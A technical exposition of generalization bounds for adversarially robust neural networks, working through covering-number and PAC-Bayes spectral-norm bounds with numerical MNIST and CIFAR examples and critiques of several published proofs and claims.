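Suppose all $n$ training inputs are the same vector $x$ of Euclidean length $B$, all labels are $+1$, and the attack is $\ell_2$. The first matrix has a single nonzero row, $M_1x/B$. Each later matrix has a single nonzero entry, $M_i$ in the middle layers and $-M_L$ in the last, so the signal passes through one unit per layer. The output falls as the input grows in the direction of $x$, so the adversary lengthens $x$ from $B$ to $B+\varepsilon$, which lowers the score to $-D$. The class also contains the zero network, whose worst score is 0.

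Now draw the random signs and let $v$ be their average. When $v$ is negative, the first network gives $|v|D$; when it is positive, the zero network gives 0. By symmetry, the expected supremum is at least half of $D$ times the average of $|v|$. Khintchine's inequality, used earlier for linear classifiers, says that this average is at least $1/\sqrt{2n}$. Hence

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge\frac{D}{2\sqrt{2n}}\approx0.35\,\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{i=1}^LM_i}{\sqrt n}.$$

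Every matrix in the construction has rank one, so its Frobenius and spectral norms are equal and the lower bound holds for both versions of the class. The product of norms, the factor $B+\varepsilon$ and the rate $1/\sqrt n$ are therefore unavoidable for worst margins on the least favourable data set. Ignoring constants, the upper bound is larger by a factor of $h\sqrt{L\ln L}$, which is about 1,400 for five layers of width 500. Because the network in the construction has one unit per layer and uses almost none of the available weights, the lower bound doesn't show whether wide layers really add complexity or whether the dependence on width is an artefact of the covering argument.

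### The bound for a small network

Suppose a network separates odd from even MNIST digits. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, and each of its three weight matrices has Frobenius norm 3. All 60,000 training images are rescaled to length 10. The adversary may change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.

The network has $78{,}400+10{,}000+100=88{,}500$ weights. The product of the norms is 27, so $D=11\cdot27=297$. Then

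$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\frac{12\cdot297\cdot\sqrt{88{,}500\,(1+\ln9)}}{\sqrt{60{,}000}}\approx7{,}700,$$

and the bound on the robust generalization gap is about $15{,}500/\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$ this is useless for an error rate. A larger margin threshold doesn't rescue it, because no margin can exceed 297, and even at $\gamma=297$ the bound is 52. Changing the norms would not help either, since the largest possible margin changes with them. In this most favourable case, the bound would drop below 1 only with about 160 million training images.

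A small change in the last step shows how much the norms contribute. The ramp loss never exceeds 1, so one can cover the losses instead of the margins. To know a loss to within $\zeta$, it is enough to know the score to within $\gamma\zeta$, and Dudley's integral now runs only from 0 to 1:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde\ell_{\mathcal F})\le12\sqrt{\frac{T\,\big(1+\ln(3LD/\gamma)\big)}n}\qquad\text{if }D\ge\gamma.$$

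At $\gamma=1$ the bound on the gap falls from 15,500 to 87. The product of norms now appears only inside a logarithm. Most of the bound comes from $\sqrt{T/n}$, the square root of the ratio of weights to examples, as in classical bounds that count parameters. The logarithmic dependence is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns margins that can grow with the norms, whereas the losses stay between 0 and 1.

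Covering the weight space solves the problem the adversary created, but it brings back the dependence on network size that norm-based bounds were meant to avoid.

### Covering the perturbations instead

Mustafa and colleagues kept a data-dependent cover of the network and gave it more data. For one training example, consider the loss at every allowed perturbation $\delta$ at once:

$$\delta\mapsto\ell(f(x+\delta),y),\qquad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon.$$

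If two networks have losses within $\zeta$ of each other at every $\delta$, their largest losses also differ by at most $\zeta$. This is the inequality behind the intermediate example. Mustafa and colleagues then replace the infinite set of perturbations by a finite one. If the loss changes by at most $\tau$ per unit of perturbation, a grid that comes within $\zeta/(2\tau)$ of every point of the ball determines all the losses to within $\zeta/2$. The remaining $\zeta/2$ is available for covering the networks. A grid of this kind needs at most

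$$\left(\frac{6\varepsilon\tau}\zeta\right)^d$$

points. Adding each of them to each training image gives an extended training set, on which the maximum over perturbations has disappeared and the theory of ordinary networks applies.

With $d=784$ and $6\varepsilon\tau/\zeta=10$, the extended set has $10^{784}$ points per image. Nobody has to construct it, and the bound still makes sense because some covering numbers depend only on the logarithm of the number of points. The cover must be accurate at every grid point, since the adversary may pick any of them. Controlling the average error over the sample, as Bartlett and colleagues did, is therefore not enough. Mustafa and colleagues instead use a cover that controls the largest error, from a 2021 paper that all three wrote with Ledent.

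For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on deep networks they obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\tilde R(f)\le\tilde R_n(f)+\frac8n+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}+\frac{CL(B+\varepsilon\sqrt d)}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{a_i^2}{s_i^2}\Big)^{1/2}\Lambda\ln n .$$

Here $\delta$ is again the failure probability, $C$ is an unspecified constant, $s_i$ limits the spectral norm of layer $i$ and $a_i$ limits its (2,1) norm. In the last layer, the largest row length and the Frobenius norm take their places. The factor $\Lambda$ contains the size of the grid:

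$$\Lambda\approx\sqrt{d\,\ln(6\varepsilon\tau n)},\qquad\tau=\frac{2r_1\sqrt{h_1}}\gamma\prod_{i=2}^Ls_i ,$$

where $r_1$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in a row of $W_1$ and $h_1$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. (The printed corollary divides by $\gamma$ once more inside the logarithm, which the proof does not require.) Apart from $\Lambda$ and $\ln n$, the result is close to the clean bound of Bartlett and colleagues with $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in place of $B$. When all layers have the same ratio $a_i/s_i$, the dependence on depth and on these ratios agrees exactly.

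The dimension appears twice in the bound. The $\sqrt d$ next to $\varepsilon$ comes from measuring the attack in $\ell_\infty$ and the images in $\ell_2$, and it disappears for an $\ell_2$ attack. The dependence in $\Lambda$ comes from the size of the grid and remains for both attacks. Mustafa and colleagues point out both dependences and acknowledge that, for linear classifiers, their bound is worse by $\sqrt d$ than earlier bounds, which needed no grid because the worst perturbation has a formula.

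### Is there an extra factor of $\sqrt{Ld}$?

*Bridging the Gap* attributes to this bound an additional factor of at least $\sqrt{Ld}$. The original formula always supports the $\sqrt d$, but the $\sqrt L$ depends on the spectral norms. It can only come from the logarithm of their product, $\ln\prod s_i=\sum\ln s_i$, which grows in proportion to depth if the norms stay above 1 by a fixed amount and is zero if they all equal 1.

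For a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of spectral norm 2, 500 units in the first hidden layer, $r_1=10$, $\gamma=1$, $\varepsilon=8/255$ and 50,000 training images, the logarithm is about 18.0, of which the later layers contribute 2.8. This gives $\Lambda\approx235$, which exceeds $\sqrt{Ld}\approx124$, but mostly because of the sample size and the first layer. With 50 layers of spectral norm 1 and otherwise the same values, $\Lambda\approx216$, well below $\sqrt{Ld}\approx392$. The lower limit $\sqrt{Ld}$ therefore holds when $\ln(6\varepsilon\tau n)\ge L$, but it can fail for deep networks whose layers barely stretch their inputs.

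The comparison also depends on the baseline. The clean cover that Mustafa and colleagues start from has a product of spectral norms inside its logarithm, so the clean bound also has a factor of order $\sqrt L$ when the norms exceed 1. Relative to that bound, the grid adds a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

*Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) reuses the covering lemma for a regularized form of adversarial training. It describes the excess over a known lower bound as a term of order $Ld\sqrt{\sum_ia_i^2/s_i^2}$. The full factor $d$ comes from counting both appearances of $\sqrt d$. The paper calls the additional terms "relatively small", which is hard to accept for images, since $d$ is 784 even for MNIST.

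### Other attacks and faster rates

Covering the perturbations helps when the adversary controls few parameters. Mustafa and colleagues apply their theorem to rotations and shears of an image, each described by a $2\times2$ matrix. These can change almost every pixel by a large amount, so no small $\ell_p$ ball contains them. But the grid needs to cover only the matrix's four entries, so the exponent $d$ becomes 4. On CIFAR-10 this reduces the square root of the exponent from 55 to 2. The attack also changes the length of an image by at most a constant factor, so $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$ becomes a constant multiple of $B$.

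*Covering the worst-case loss of deep networks* suggests reducing the dimension for ordinary attacks too, by projecting images onto a space of dimension $d'<d$ before classification. An adversary who can affect the network only through $d'$ coordinates should contribute to the bound in proportion to $\sqrt{d'}$ instead of $\sqrt d$. The paper presents the general version, in which the bound accounts for how the network itself limits the adversary, as a hypothesis for future work.

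The paper also contains a bound that shrinks like $1/n$, up to logarithms, instead of $1/\sqrt n$. It uses a smooth version of the ramp loss and requires the worst-case training loss to be zero, which means every training example has a robust margin of at least $\gamma$. Adversarial training often comes close to fitting the training set, so this condition is not unreasonable. However, the leading term is essentially the square of the ordinary complexity term, multiplied by large constants. Squaring helps if the ordinary term is below 1. Before constants, 0.1 becomes 0.01, but 50 becomes 2,500.

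The small MNIST network makes it possible to compare the two ways of covering. Suppose its hidden layers have spectral norm 1.5 and rows of equal length, so that each (2,1) norm is 30 and the ratio $a_i/s_i$ is 20. Both bounds contain

$$\frac{B+\varepsilon}{\gamma\sqrt n}\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i$$

for an $\ell_2$ attack, if the weight-space bound uses spectral norms. At $\gamma=1$ the weight-space cover multiplies this by about 13,000, and the grid by about 100,000 times the unspecified constant $C$. Increasing the hidden layers to 10,000 units each, with all norms unchanged, raises the first multiplier to about 450,000, because it counts every new weight. The second stays nearly the same, since the width enters it only through logarithms.

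## A PAC-Bayes bound in spectral norms (2023)

At NeurIPS 2023, Xiao and colleagues, including three of the four researchers behind the weight-space cover, presented a PAC-Bayes bound that is simpler than either bound of 2022. They proved that the ordinary bound of Neyshabur and colleagues also holds for the worst-case loss if $B+\varepsilon$ replaces $B$. The theorem needs neither a surrogate loss nor a lower limit on gradients. The proof compares a network with a noisy copy of itself, reusing the inequality behind the intermediate adversarial example.

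### Scores can jump when margins do not

The ordinary proof adds noise $u$ to the weights $w$ and requires every score to change by less than $\gamma/4$. Under attack, changing the weights also changes the worst input. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the combined change in the scores has no reasonable general bound, and a one-layer example confirms this. Suppose a network gives an input $x$ the scores $(10+w)x$ and $10x$, and the first class is correct, so the margin is $wx$. At $x=1$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, if $w=0.01$, the adversary lowers the input to 0.9, and the scores are 9.009 and 9. If $w=-0.01$, the adversary raises the input to 1.1, and the scores are 10.989 and 11. Both scores change by about 2, and they would do so for any smaller change in $w$ that also flips its sign.

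The jump can be bounded, but the bound contains the term $2\varepsilon\prod_i\|W_i\|$, which doesn't shrink as the noise does. With this bound, the proof would work only for margins too large for the attack to overturn. The gradient assumption of Farnia and colleagues avoids this problem by excluding points like this one, where the margin is almost flat.

The robust margin changes much less, by only 0.02, because here it equals the worst score in the one-weight model. The adversary moved both scores together, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared movement. More generally, the robust margin is the minimum of a single number over a fixed set of inputs, so the lemma on intermediate examples applies to it, though not to a vector of scores.

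### How far noise can move the robust margin

The first step concerns a fixed input $x$. Suppose the noise in each layer satisfies $\|U_i\|\le\|W_i\|/L$, and let $\Delta_i$ be the length of the change in the output of layer $i$. The next layer passes on this change and adds one of its own:

$$\Delta_{i+1}\le\big(\|W_{i+1}\|+\|U_{i+1}\|\big)\Delta_i+\|U_{i+1}\|\,\|x\|_2\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|.$$

The first bracket is at most $(1+1/L)\|W_{i+1}\|$. Over $L$ layers, the extra factors multiply to at most $(1+1/L)^L\le e$, which gives the constant $e$ in the estimate of Neyshabur and colleagues.

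Now let $m_{ij}(f(x))=f(x)_i-f(x)_j$ be the margin between two classes. It is a difference of two scores, so it changes by at most twice as much as the vector of scores:

$$\big|m_{ij}(f_{w+u}(x))-m_{ij}(f_w(x))\big|\le2eB\Big(\prod_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|\Big)\sum_{k=1}^L\frac{\|U_k\|}{\|W_k\|}.$$

(A factor of $\sqrt2$ would be enough, but this affects only the constant.)

The second step brings in the adversary. Let $\tilde m_{ij}(f,x)$ be the smallest value of $m_{ij}(f(x'))$ over all $x'$ within an $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. By the lemma on intermediate examples, the robust margins of two networks differ by at most the difference of their ordinary margins at one shared input. That input has length at most $B+\varepsilon$, so

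$$\big|\tilde m_{ij}(f_{w+u},x)-\tilde m_{ij}(f_w,x)\big|\le2e(B+\varepsilon)\Big(\prod_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|\Big)\sum_{k=1}^L\frac{\|U_k\|}{\|W_k\|}.$$

The robust margin of an example with label $y$ is the smallest of the values $\tilde m_{yj}$ over the other classes $j$, because the order of the minima over classes and perturbations doesn't matter. If none of these values changes by more than some amount, neither does the robust margin, so the number of classes does not appear in the estimate.

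### The PAC-Bayes lemma for robust margins

Let $\tilde L_0(f)$ be the robust error rate on new data, and let $\tilde L_{n,\gamma}(f)$ be the share of training examples with robust margin at most $\gamma$. Suppose that, with probability at least one half over the noise, every $\tilde m_{ij}$ at every possible input moves by less than $\gamma/2$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

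$$\tilde L_0(f_w)\le\tilde L_{n,\gamma}(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{6n}\delta}{n-1}}.$$

The proof uses only the noise that meets the condition. If the original network misclassifies some perturbation of a new example, its robust margin there is at most 0, and the noisy network's is at most $\gamma/2$. Similarly, if the noisy network's robust margin on a training example is at most $\gamma/2$, the original's is at most $\gamma$. The PAC-Bayes inequality from the introduction, applied at the threshold $\gamma/2$, relates the noisy network's training and test losses. Discarding the rest of the noise raises the divergence from KL to at most $2(\mathrm{KL}+1)$, since at least half of the noise remains.

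The lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues assumes that each score moves by less than $\gamma/4$, but its proof uses this only to conclude that each margin moves by less than $\gamma/2$. Xiao and colleagues assume the margin condition directly. This makes the proof work under attack, where the margin condition still holds but the score condition fails.

### Choosing the noise

In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing another by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so one can assume that all layers have the same spectral norm $\beta$. This rescaling also preserves the product of the spectral norms and the ratios $\|W_i\|_F/\|W_i\|$.

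Give every weight independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard tail bound for random matrices implies that, with probability at least one half,

$$\|U_i\|\le\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}\quad\text{in every layer.}$$

Inserting this into the estimate for the robust margin shows how small the noise must be to keep the movement below $\gamma/2$:

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{42\,L(B+\varepsilon)\,\tilde\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4Lh)}} .$$

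Here $\tilde\beta$ is an approximation to $\beta$. The prior is a zero-mean Gaussian with the same $\sigma$. It must not depend on the trained weights, so it can't involve $\beta$. The proof therefore fixes a grid of values $\tilde\beta$ in advance, establishes the bound for each, and uses the bound for the value within $\beta/L$ of $\beta$. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that about $Ln^{1/(2L)}$ values are enough, because the theorem holds trivially for very small and very large $\beta$. For five layers and 50,000 examples, the grid has about 15 values and adds only a logarithmic term to the bound.

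With this noise, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\frac{|w|^2}{2\sigma^2}=O\left(\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)}{\gamma^2}\,\Phi\right),\qquad\Phi=\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|^2\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|^2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the form of spectral complexity used in this bound. The final theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all weights at once,

$$\tilde L_0(f)\le\tilde L_{n,\gamma}(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi+\ln\frac{Ln}\delta}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

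When $\varepsilon=0$, robust margins become ordinary margins and the bound is exactly that of Neyshabur and colleagues. For fixed weights and $\gamma$, the attack multiplies the main term by $(B+\varepsilon)/B$.

The training term $\tilde L_{n,\gamma}$ counts correctly classified examples as errors if their robust margin is between 0 and $\gamma$. A bound on the robust generalization gap itself must therefore add the fraction of such examples. $\tilde L_{n,\gamma}$ is also hard to compute in practice, because an attack such as PGD finds only some of the small robust margins and so underestimates it.

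### A three-layer example

Take a classifier for MNIST digits with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs. Let the spectral norms be 3, 2 and 1.5 and the Frobenius norms 6, 4 and 3. All 60,000 training images have length 10, the $\ell_2$ radius is 1 and $\gamma=1$. Then $\Phi=81\cdot12=972$. The main term of the bound, before constants, is the product of these factors:

| Factor | Formula | Value |
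|---|---|---|
| Length of attacked inputs | $B+\varepsilon$ | 11 |
| Product of spectral norms | $\prod_i\lVert W_i\rVert$ | 9 |
| Directions used by the layers | $\big(\sum_i\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2/\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^{1/2}$ | 3.5 |
| Depth and width | $L\sqrt{h\ln(Lh)}$ | 234 |
| Margin | $1/\gamma$ | 1 |
| Sample size | $1/\sqrt n$ | 1/245 |

The result is about 328, or about 42,000 with the constants from the proof. A larger margin threshold does not make the bound informative, because no robust margin in this network can exceed $\sqrt2\cdot10\cdot9\approx127$, and even at that threshold the bound is 2.6 before constants.

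Depth and width contribute the largest factor, which nearly cancels the reduction from having 60,000 examples. The attack contributes the smallest, raising the bound by 10%, from 298 to 328. Raising all the weights by 10% would increase the bound by 33%, because the bound multiplies the spectral norms of three layers. In a ten-layer network, the same change would increase it by 159%. Any large difference between ordinary and robust bounds must therefore come from the trained weights or the margins.

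### Comparison with the attack-specific bound

The theorem of Farnia and colleagues for the fast gradient method has the same overall form, so one can compare the two term by term:

| | Farnia and colleagues, FGM | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Error under one fixed attack | Worst-case error |
| Input length | $B+\varepsilon$ | $B+\varepsilon$ |
| Depth and width | $L^2h\ln(Lh)$ | $L^2h\ln(Lh)$ |
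| Complexity | $A^2\,\Phi$ | $\Phi$ |
| Confidence term | $L\ln\frac{Ln\ln M}\delta$ | $\ln\frac{Ln}\delta$ |
| Activation | Smooth, such as tanh | ReLU |
| Extra assumptions | Gradient at least $\kappa$, layer norms within a factor $M$ of their geometric mean | None |

The main difference is the factor $A=1+\frac\varepsilon\kappa PG$, where $P$ is the product of the spectral norms and $G$ is the sum of the partial products. In the three-layer example, $G=3+6+9=18$, so $A$ is 19 even with the largest possible $\kappa$, which is $P$, and 163 with $\kappa=1$. Xiao and colleagues restate the earlier theorem for ReLU networks and omit the square on $A$, so their comparison understates the improvement. The larger confidence term and the constant $M$ arise because smooth activations don't allow the rescaling that gives all layers the same norm.

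The new theorem and the old one bound different gaps, so the new one does not make the old one redundant. The new bound requires the worst-case training loss, so someone who has measured only the FGM training error can't use it. Xiao and colleagues say they give a tighter bound for a gap that is much larger in practice. In Farnia and colleagues' experiments, however, AlexNet's gap on CIFAR-10 was only 5 points larger under the iterative attack than under FGM.

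Xiao and colleagues also call their bound tighter than the earlier ones based on Rademacher complexity and covering numbers, but for some networks the weight-space cover gives a smaller bound when stated in spectral norms. Suppose every layer has the same ratio $r=\|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|^2$, which roughly measures how many directions the layer uses. Up to constants and logarithms, the PAC-Bayes bound is smaller when $r<h/L^2$, or $r<20$ for five layers of width 500. Above that threshold, the cover gives the smaller bound.

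### Other attacks and residual networks

For an $\ell_p$ attack, Xiao and colleagues measure the inputs in the same norm and replace $B+\varepsilon$ by

$$\max\big(1,\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}\big)(B+\varepsilon),$$

the same conversion as in the weight-space cover, with the same factor $\sqrt d$ for $\ell_\infty$.

The second extension is more general and often tighter. It lets the adversary replace $x$ with any member of a set $C(x)$, which need not be a ball. Comparing two robust margins requires only that $C(x)$ be the same for both networks. The theorem then holds with $B+\varepsilon$ replaced by the Euclidean length of the longest input the adversary can produce. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, this length is at most $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$, with $B$ measured in Euclidean length, so the factor $\sqrt d$ no longer multiplies the clean-input term.

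The extension also shows how little the formula depends on the attack. If an adversary can permute an image's pixels in any way, the image's length doesn't change, so the bound is the same as without an attack. The bound is also the same if the adversary can replace the image with any other image of length at most $B$. No classifier could resist that adversary, but the theorem is still correct, because the training error would be as bad as the test error. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a less artificial case, an earlier bound of this type for graph networks in which the adversary may change node features by up to $\varepsilon$ and rewire the graph's edges in any way. Of these two changes, only the $\varepsilon$ appears in the bound, because the network normalizes its connections so that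 no graph can lengthen the signal.

The third extension covers a simplified residual network in which each layer adds its input to its output, $f^i=W_i\phi(f^{i-1})+f^{i-1}$. Such a layer can stretch a vector by up to $\|W_i\|+1$, so the spectral complexity becomes

$$\Phi_{\mathrm{res}}=\prod_{i=1}^L(\|W_i\|+1)^2\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{(\|W_i\|+1)^2}.$$

The added 1 greatly increases the product in deep networks. For twenty layers with spectral norm 1, the product is 1 in an ordinary network but about a million with the added 1. If the norms are 0.1, the product with the added 1 is only 6.7. The theorem also doesn't cover the convolutions and normalization layers in real ResNets.

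The published proof is incomplete at one step of the residual case. Rescaling the layers to equal norms changes the function a residual network computes, so a single noise level no longer gives the stated sum in general. One could use a separate noise level and grid for each layer, but the confidence term would then grow by a factor of about $L$, as in the theorem of Farnia and colleagues.

### What the theorem implies about the gap

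Earlier robust bounds were larger than their ordinary counterparts because of additional terms, such as the factor $A$ or the dependence on dimension. Xiao and colleagues attribute these terms "solely" to mathematical considerations and reject the hypothesis that they describe what makes robust generalization hard. They name three remaining differences between the robust and ordinary settings: the inputs are slightly longer, which matters little; the robust margin is smaller; and adversarial training produces different weights, whose spectral complexity was larger in their experiments. They consider this complexity, normalized by the margin, the likely cause of the difficulty.

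The first half of this argument is sound. A valid bound without $A$ proves that the worst-case gap need not grow with $A$ when the norms and margins stay fixed, so a proof that introduces such a term gives a bound that is looser than necessary in its dependence on $A$.

The second half does not follow from the theorem, because an upper bound limits how large a gap can be but does not determine how large it is. In the three-layer example, the bounds of 298 and 328 are compatible with a clean gap of 10 points and a robust gap of 50, or the reverse. When both bounds exceed 1, we can't infer the ratio of the gaps from the ratio of the bounds. Showing that spectral complexity causes the gap would require a matching lower bound for trained networks, or experiments that change the complexity and hold other things constant.

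Spectral complexity also cannot explain by itself why the wide ResNet that Schmidt and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a robust gap of about 50 points but a clean gap of only about 13. Both gaps come from the same weights, so $\Phi$ is identical. The attacked inputs are at most about 6% longer than the clean ones, so within the formula only the margins, which the theorem takes as given, can account for the rest of the difference.

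### S2O and the statistics of weights

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, use the theorem to motivate a new regularizer for adversarial training. They regard independent noise as an unrealistic assumption about a network's weights, and allow the noise within a layer to be correlated. Each weight's noise still has variance $\sigma^2$, and $R_i$ is the correlation matrix for layer $i$. The matrices $R_i^c=\mathbb E[U_i^\top U_i]/\sigma^2$ and $R_i^r=\mathbb E[U_iU_i^\top]/\sigma^2$ describe correlations between columns and between rows. Their bound replaces the square root in the theorem by

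$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2c^2\,\Phi\Big(\sum_i\big(\|R_i^c\|^{1/2}+\|R_i^r\|^{1/2}\big)\Big)^2-\sum_i\ln\det R_i+\ln\frac{Ln}\delta}{\gamma^2n}},$$

where $c$ contains logarithms of the depth and width. For independent noise in $h\times h$ layers, $R_i^c$ and $R_i^r$ both have norm $h$ and the determinant is 1. The sum over layers is then $2L\sqrt h$, and the theorem of Xiao and colleagues returns up to constants.

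Independent noise already gives the smallest value of this bound, which Jin and colleagues present as an improvement. With equal variances, the norms of $R_i^c$ and $R_i^r$ can't fall below $h$ and the determinant can't exceed 1, so correlation can only make the expression larger. For a layer of width 500, a uniform correlation of 0.1 between all weights multiplies each square root of a norm by about 7. The noise is also a device of the proof and doesn't describe how trained weights behave. One can therefore choose independent noise for any trained weights and get the smaller bound, so changing the estimated correlations does not improve the guarantee.

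More flexible noise can help if the variances differ. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on S2O, optimize the whole noise covariance in the proof. They can then add more noise in weight-space directions that hardly affect the output, which lowers the divergence. Liang and colleagues combine this idea with the robust-margin argument for graph networks. With $K$ classes, the output has at most $K$ independent directions of sensitivity to each block of weights, and the leading dimension factor in their bound is $K$ instead of the hidden width.

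The S2O regularizer is derived from the bound through several approximations. Jin and colleagues first replace the norms and the determinant with $\|R_i\|_F^2$, which is also smallest for uncorrelated weights. They estimate $R_i$ from the inverse Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and approximate that by a product of two smaller matrices. They keep only the matrix that depends on the layer's inputs and, to save time, use it only for the last layer. The penalty therefore discourages correlation among that layer's input features. Jin and colleagues compute it on both clean and attacked images, which lengthens training by about 20%.

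The method raises robust accuracy in most of their experiments. The following results are for $\ell_\infty$ attacks:

| Data, network and training method | Attack | Without S2O | With S2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, adversarial training | PGD-20 | 52.77% | 55.11% |
| The same | AutoAttack | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, adversarial training | PGD-20 | 28.02% | 30.58% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, adversarial training | PGD-20 | 60.91% | 64.83% |
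| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, TRADES | AutoAttack | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, TRADES and AWP | AutoAttack | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, one million synthetic images | AutoAttack | 61.0% | 61.4% |

TRADES penalizes differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version, and AWP also perturbs the weights adversarially during training.

Jin and colleagues also report that, for the first network in the table, a penalty weight of 0.1 reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under PGD-20 from 9.56 to 6.39 points. Most of the reduction came from higher test accuracy, which rose by 2.34 points, while training accuracy fell by 0.83. A weight of 0.3 reduced the gap further, to 5.12 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.5%, compared with 47.1% without the penalty.

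These experiments test the regularizer but not the theorem. Jin and colleagues show that the estimated correlations fell and the determinant rose, as intended, but they do not report the spectral complexity, the margins or the value of the bound. The connection to the theorem is also weaker because they first presented the method in 2022, a year before the theorem appeared. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) borrows from the proof more directly, using the perturbation bound for robust margins as a lemma in its own PAC-Bayes argument.

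## A bound without the width factor (2024)

Every bound so far for the worst-case loss of a deep network contains an explicit size factor that is absent from the ordinary bound of Bartlett and colleagues. The factor is $h$ for the weight-space cover, $\sqrt d$ for the cover of perturbations and $\sqrt h$ for the PAC-Bayes theorem. In *Bridging the Gap*, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in 2024, Xiao, Sun, Long and Su state a bound in which width and input dimension appear only inside logarithms. The printed proof has a gap that a short argument closes. The norms in the bound can still depend heavily on width.

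### The theorem

Fix two limits for each layer in advance. The spectral norm satisfies $\|W_i\|\le s_i$, and the entrywise $\ell_1$ norm $\|W_i\|_1$, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights in the matrix, is at most $a_i$. Let $\tilde B$ be the largest Euclidean length of any input that the adversary can produce from a training example. For ReLU networks and the ramp loss, the theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every network within the limits,

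$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\le\tilde O\left(\frac{\tilde B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{a_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right).$$

The left side is the robust generalization gap, with no surrogate loss and no fixed attack. As in the PAC-Bayes theorem, the set of allowed perturbations can have any shape and affects the bound only through the input length, here $\tilde B$. This length is at most $B+\varepsilon$ for an $\ell_2$ attack and $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

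The limits $s_i$ and $a_i$ must not depend on the training data. Bartlett and colleagues removed the same restriction from their bound, and their method also works here. They proved the bound for a grid of limits at once, which adds a term that grows only like the square root of a logarithm of the norms.

### A cover fixed before the inputs

The clean proof covers a layer's outputs on the training set, but an adversary can change the inputs after seeing the weights. *Bridging the Gap* therefore introduces the uniform covering number. Let $\mathcal W$ be a class of weight matrices. A finite set $\mathcal C$ of matrices is a uniform cover at scale $\eta$ if, for every $W$ in $\mathcal W$ and every input $x$ of length at most $b$, some $C$ in $\mathcal C$ satisfies

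$$\|Wx-Cx\|_2\le\eta.$$

The uniform covering number is the size of the smallest such set. The set must be the same for all inputs, but the definition allows a different member for each input.

Random sampling shows that a fairly small set is enough. Suppose $\|W\|_1\le a$. We pick the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ of $W$ with probability $|W_{jk}|/a$, then form a matrix with $\pm a$ in that position, matching the sign of $W_{jk}$, and zeros elsewhere. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, we use the zero matrix for the remainder. The expected value of this random matrix is $W$.

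For example, if a matrix has the single row $(3,-1)$, then $a=4$. The random matrix is $(4,0)$ with probability $\tfrac34$ and $(0,-4)$ with probability $\tfrac14$, so its average is $(3,-1)$, as required.

Now average $k$ independent draws and call the result $\hat W$. For a fixed input $x$ of length at most $b$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat Wx-Wx\|_2^2\le\frac{a^2b^2}k.$$

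At least one possible outcome must do as well as the average, so $k=\lceil a^2b^2/\eta^2\rceil$ draws suffice to approximate $Wx$ to within $\eta$. An $h\times h$ matrix has $h^2$ positions and two signs, and there is also the zero matrix, so each draw has at most $3h^2$ outcomes. The set of all possible averages has at most $(3h^2)^k$ members, and it doesn't depend on $x$. The logarithm of the uniform covering number is therefore at most

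$$\Big\lceil\frac{a^2b^2}{\eta^2}\Big\rceil\ln(3h^2).$$

This is Maurey's sparsification lemma, which Bartlett and colleagues also used. In the clean case, they knew the inputs to each layer, so they could collect them in a matrix and rescale its columns to length 1 before sampling. This gave them a better bound, which needs only the (2,1) norm. Under attack, the column lengths depend on the adversary's choices, so the columns can't be rescaled in advance. The cover that works without rescaling uses the entrywise norm instead.

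### The gap in the induction

The proof then combines the layers by induction. It approximates a network $f$ by a network $f'$ from the cover. The lemma on intermediate adversarial examples gives an input $\bar x$, shared by both networks, such that their worst-case losses are close if their outputs at $\bar x$ are close.

The shared input $\bar x$ depends on $f'$, which makes the argument circular. The definition of a uniform cover guarantees that some member is close to $f$ at $\bar x$, but that member may not be $f'$. Switching to that member changes the shared input, so the guarantee has to be applied again at the new input. *Bridging the Gap* does not address this circularity and assumes that $f'$ is close to $f$ at $\bar x$.

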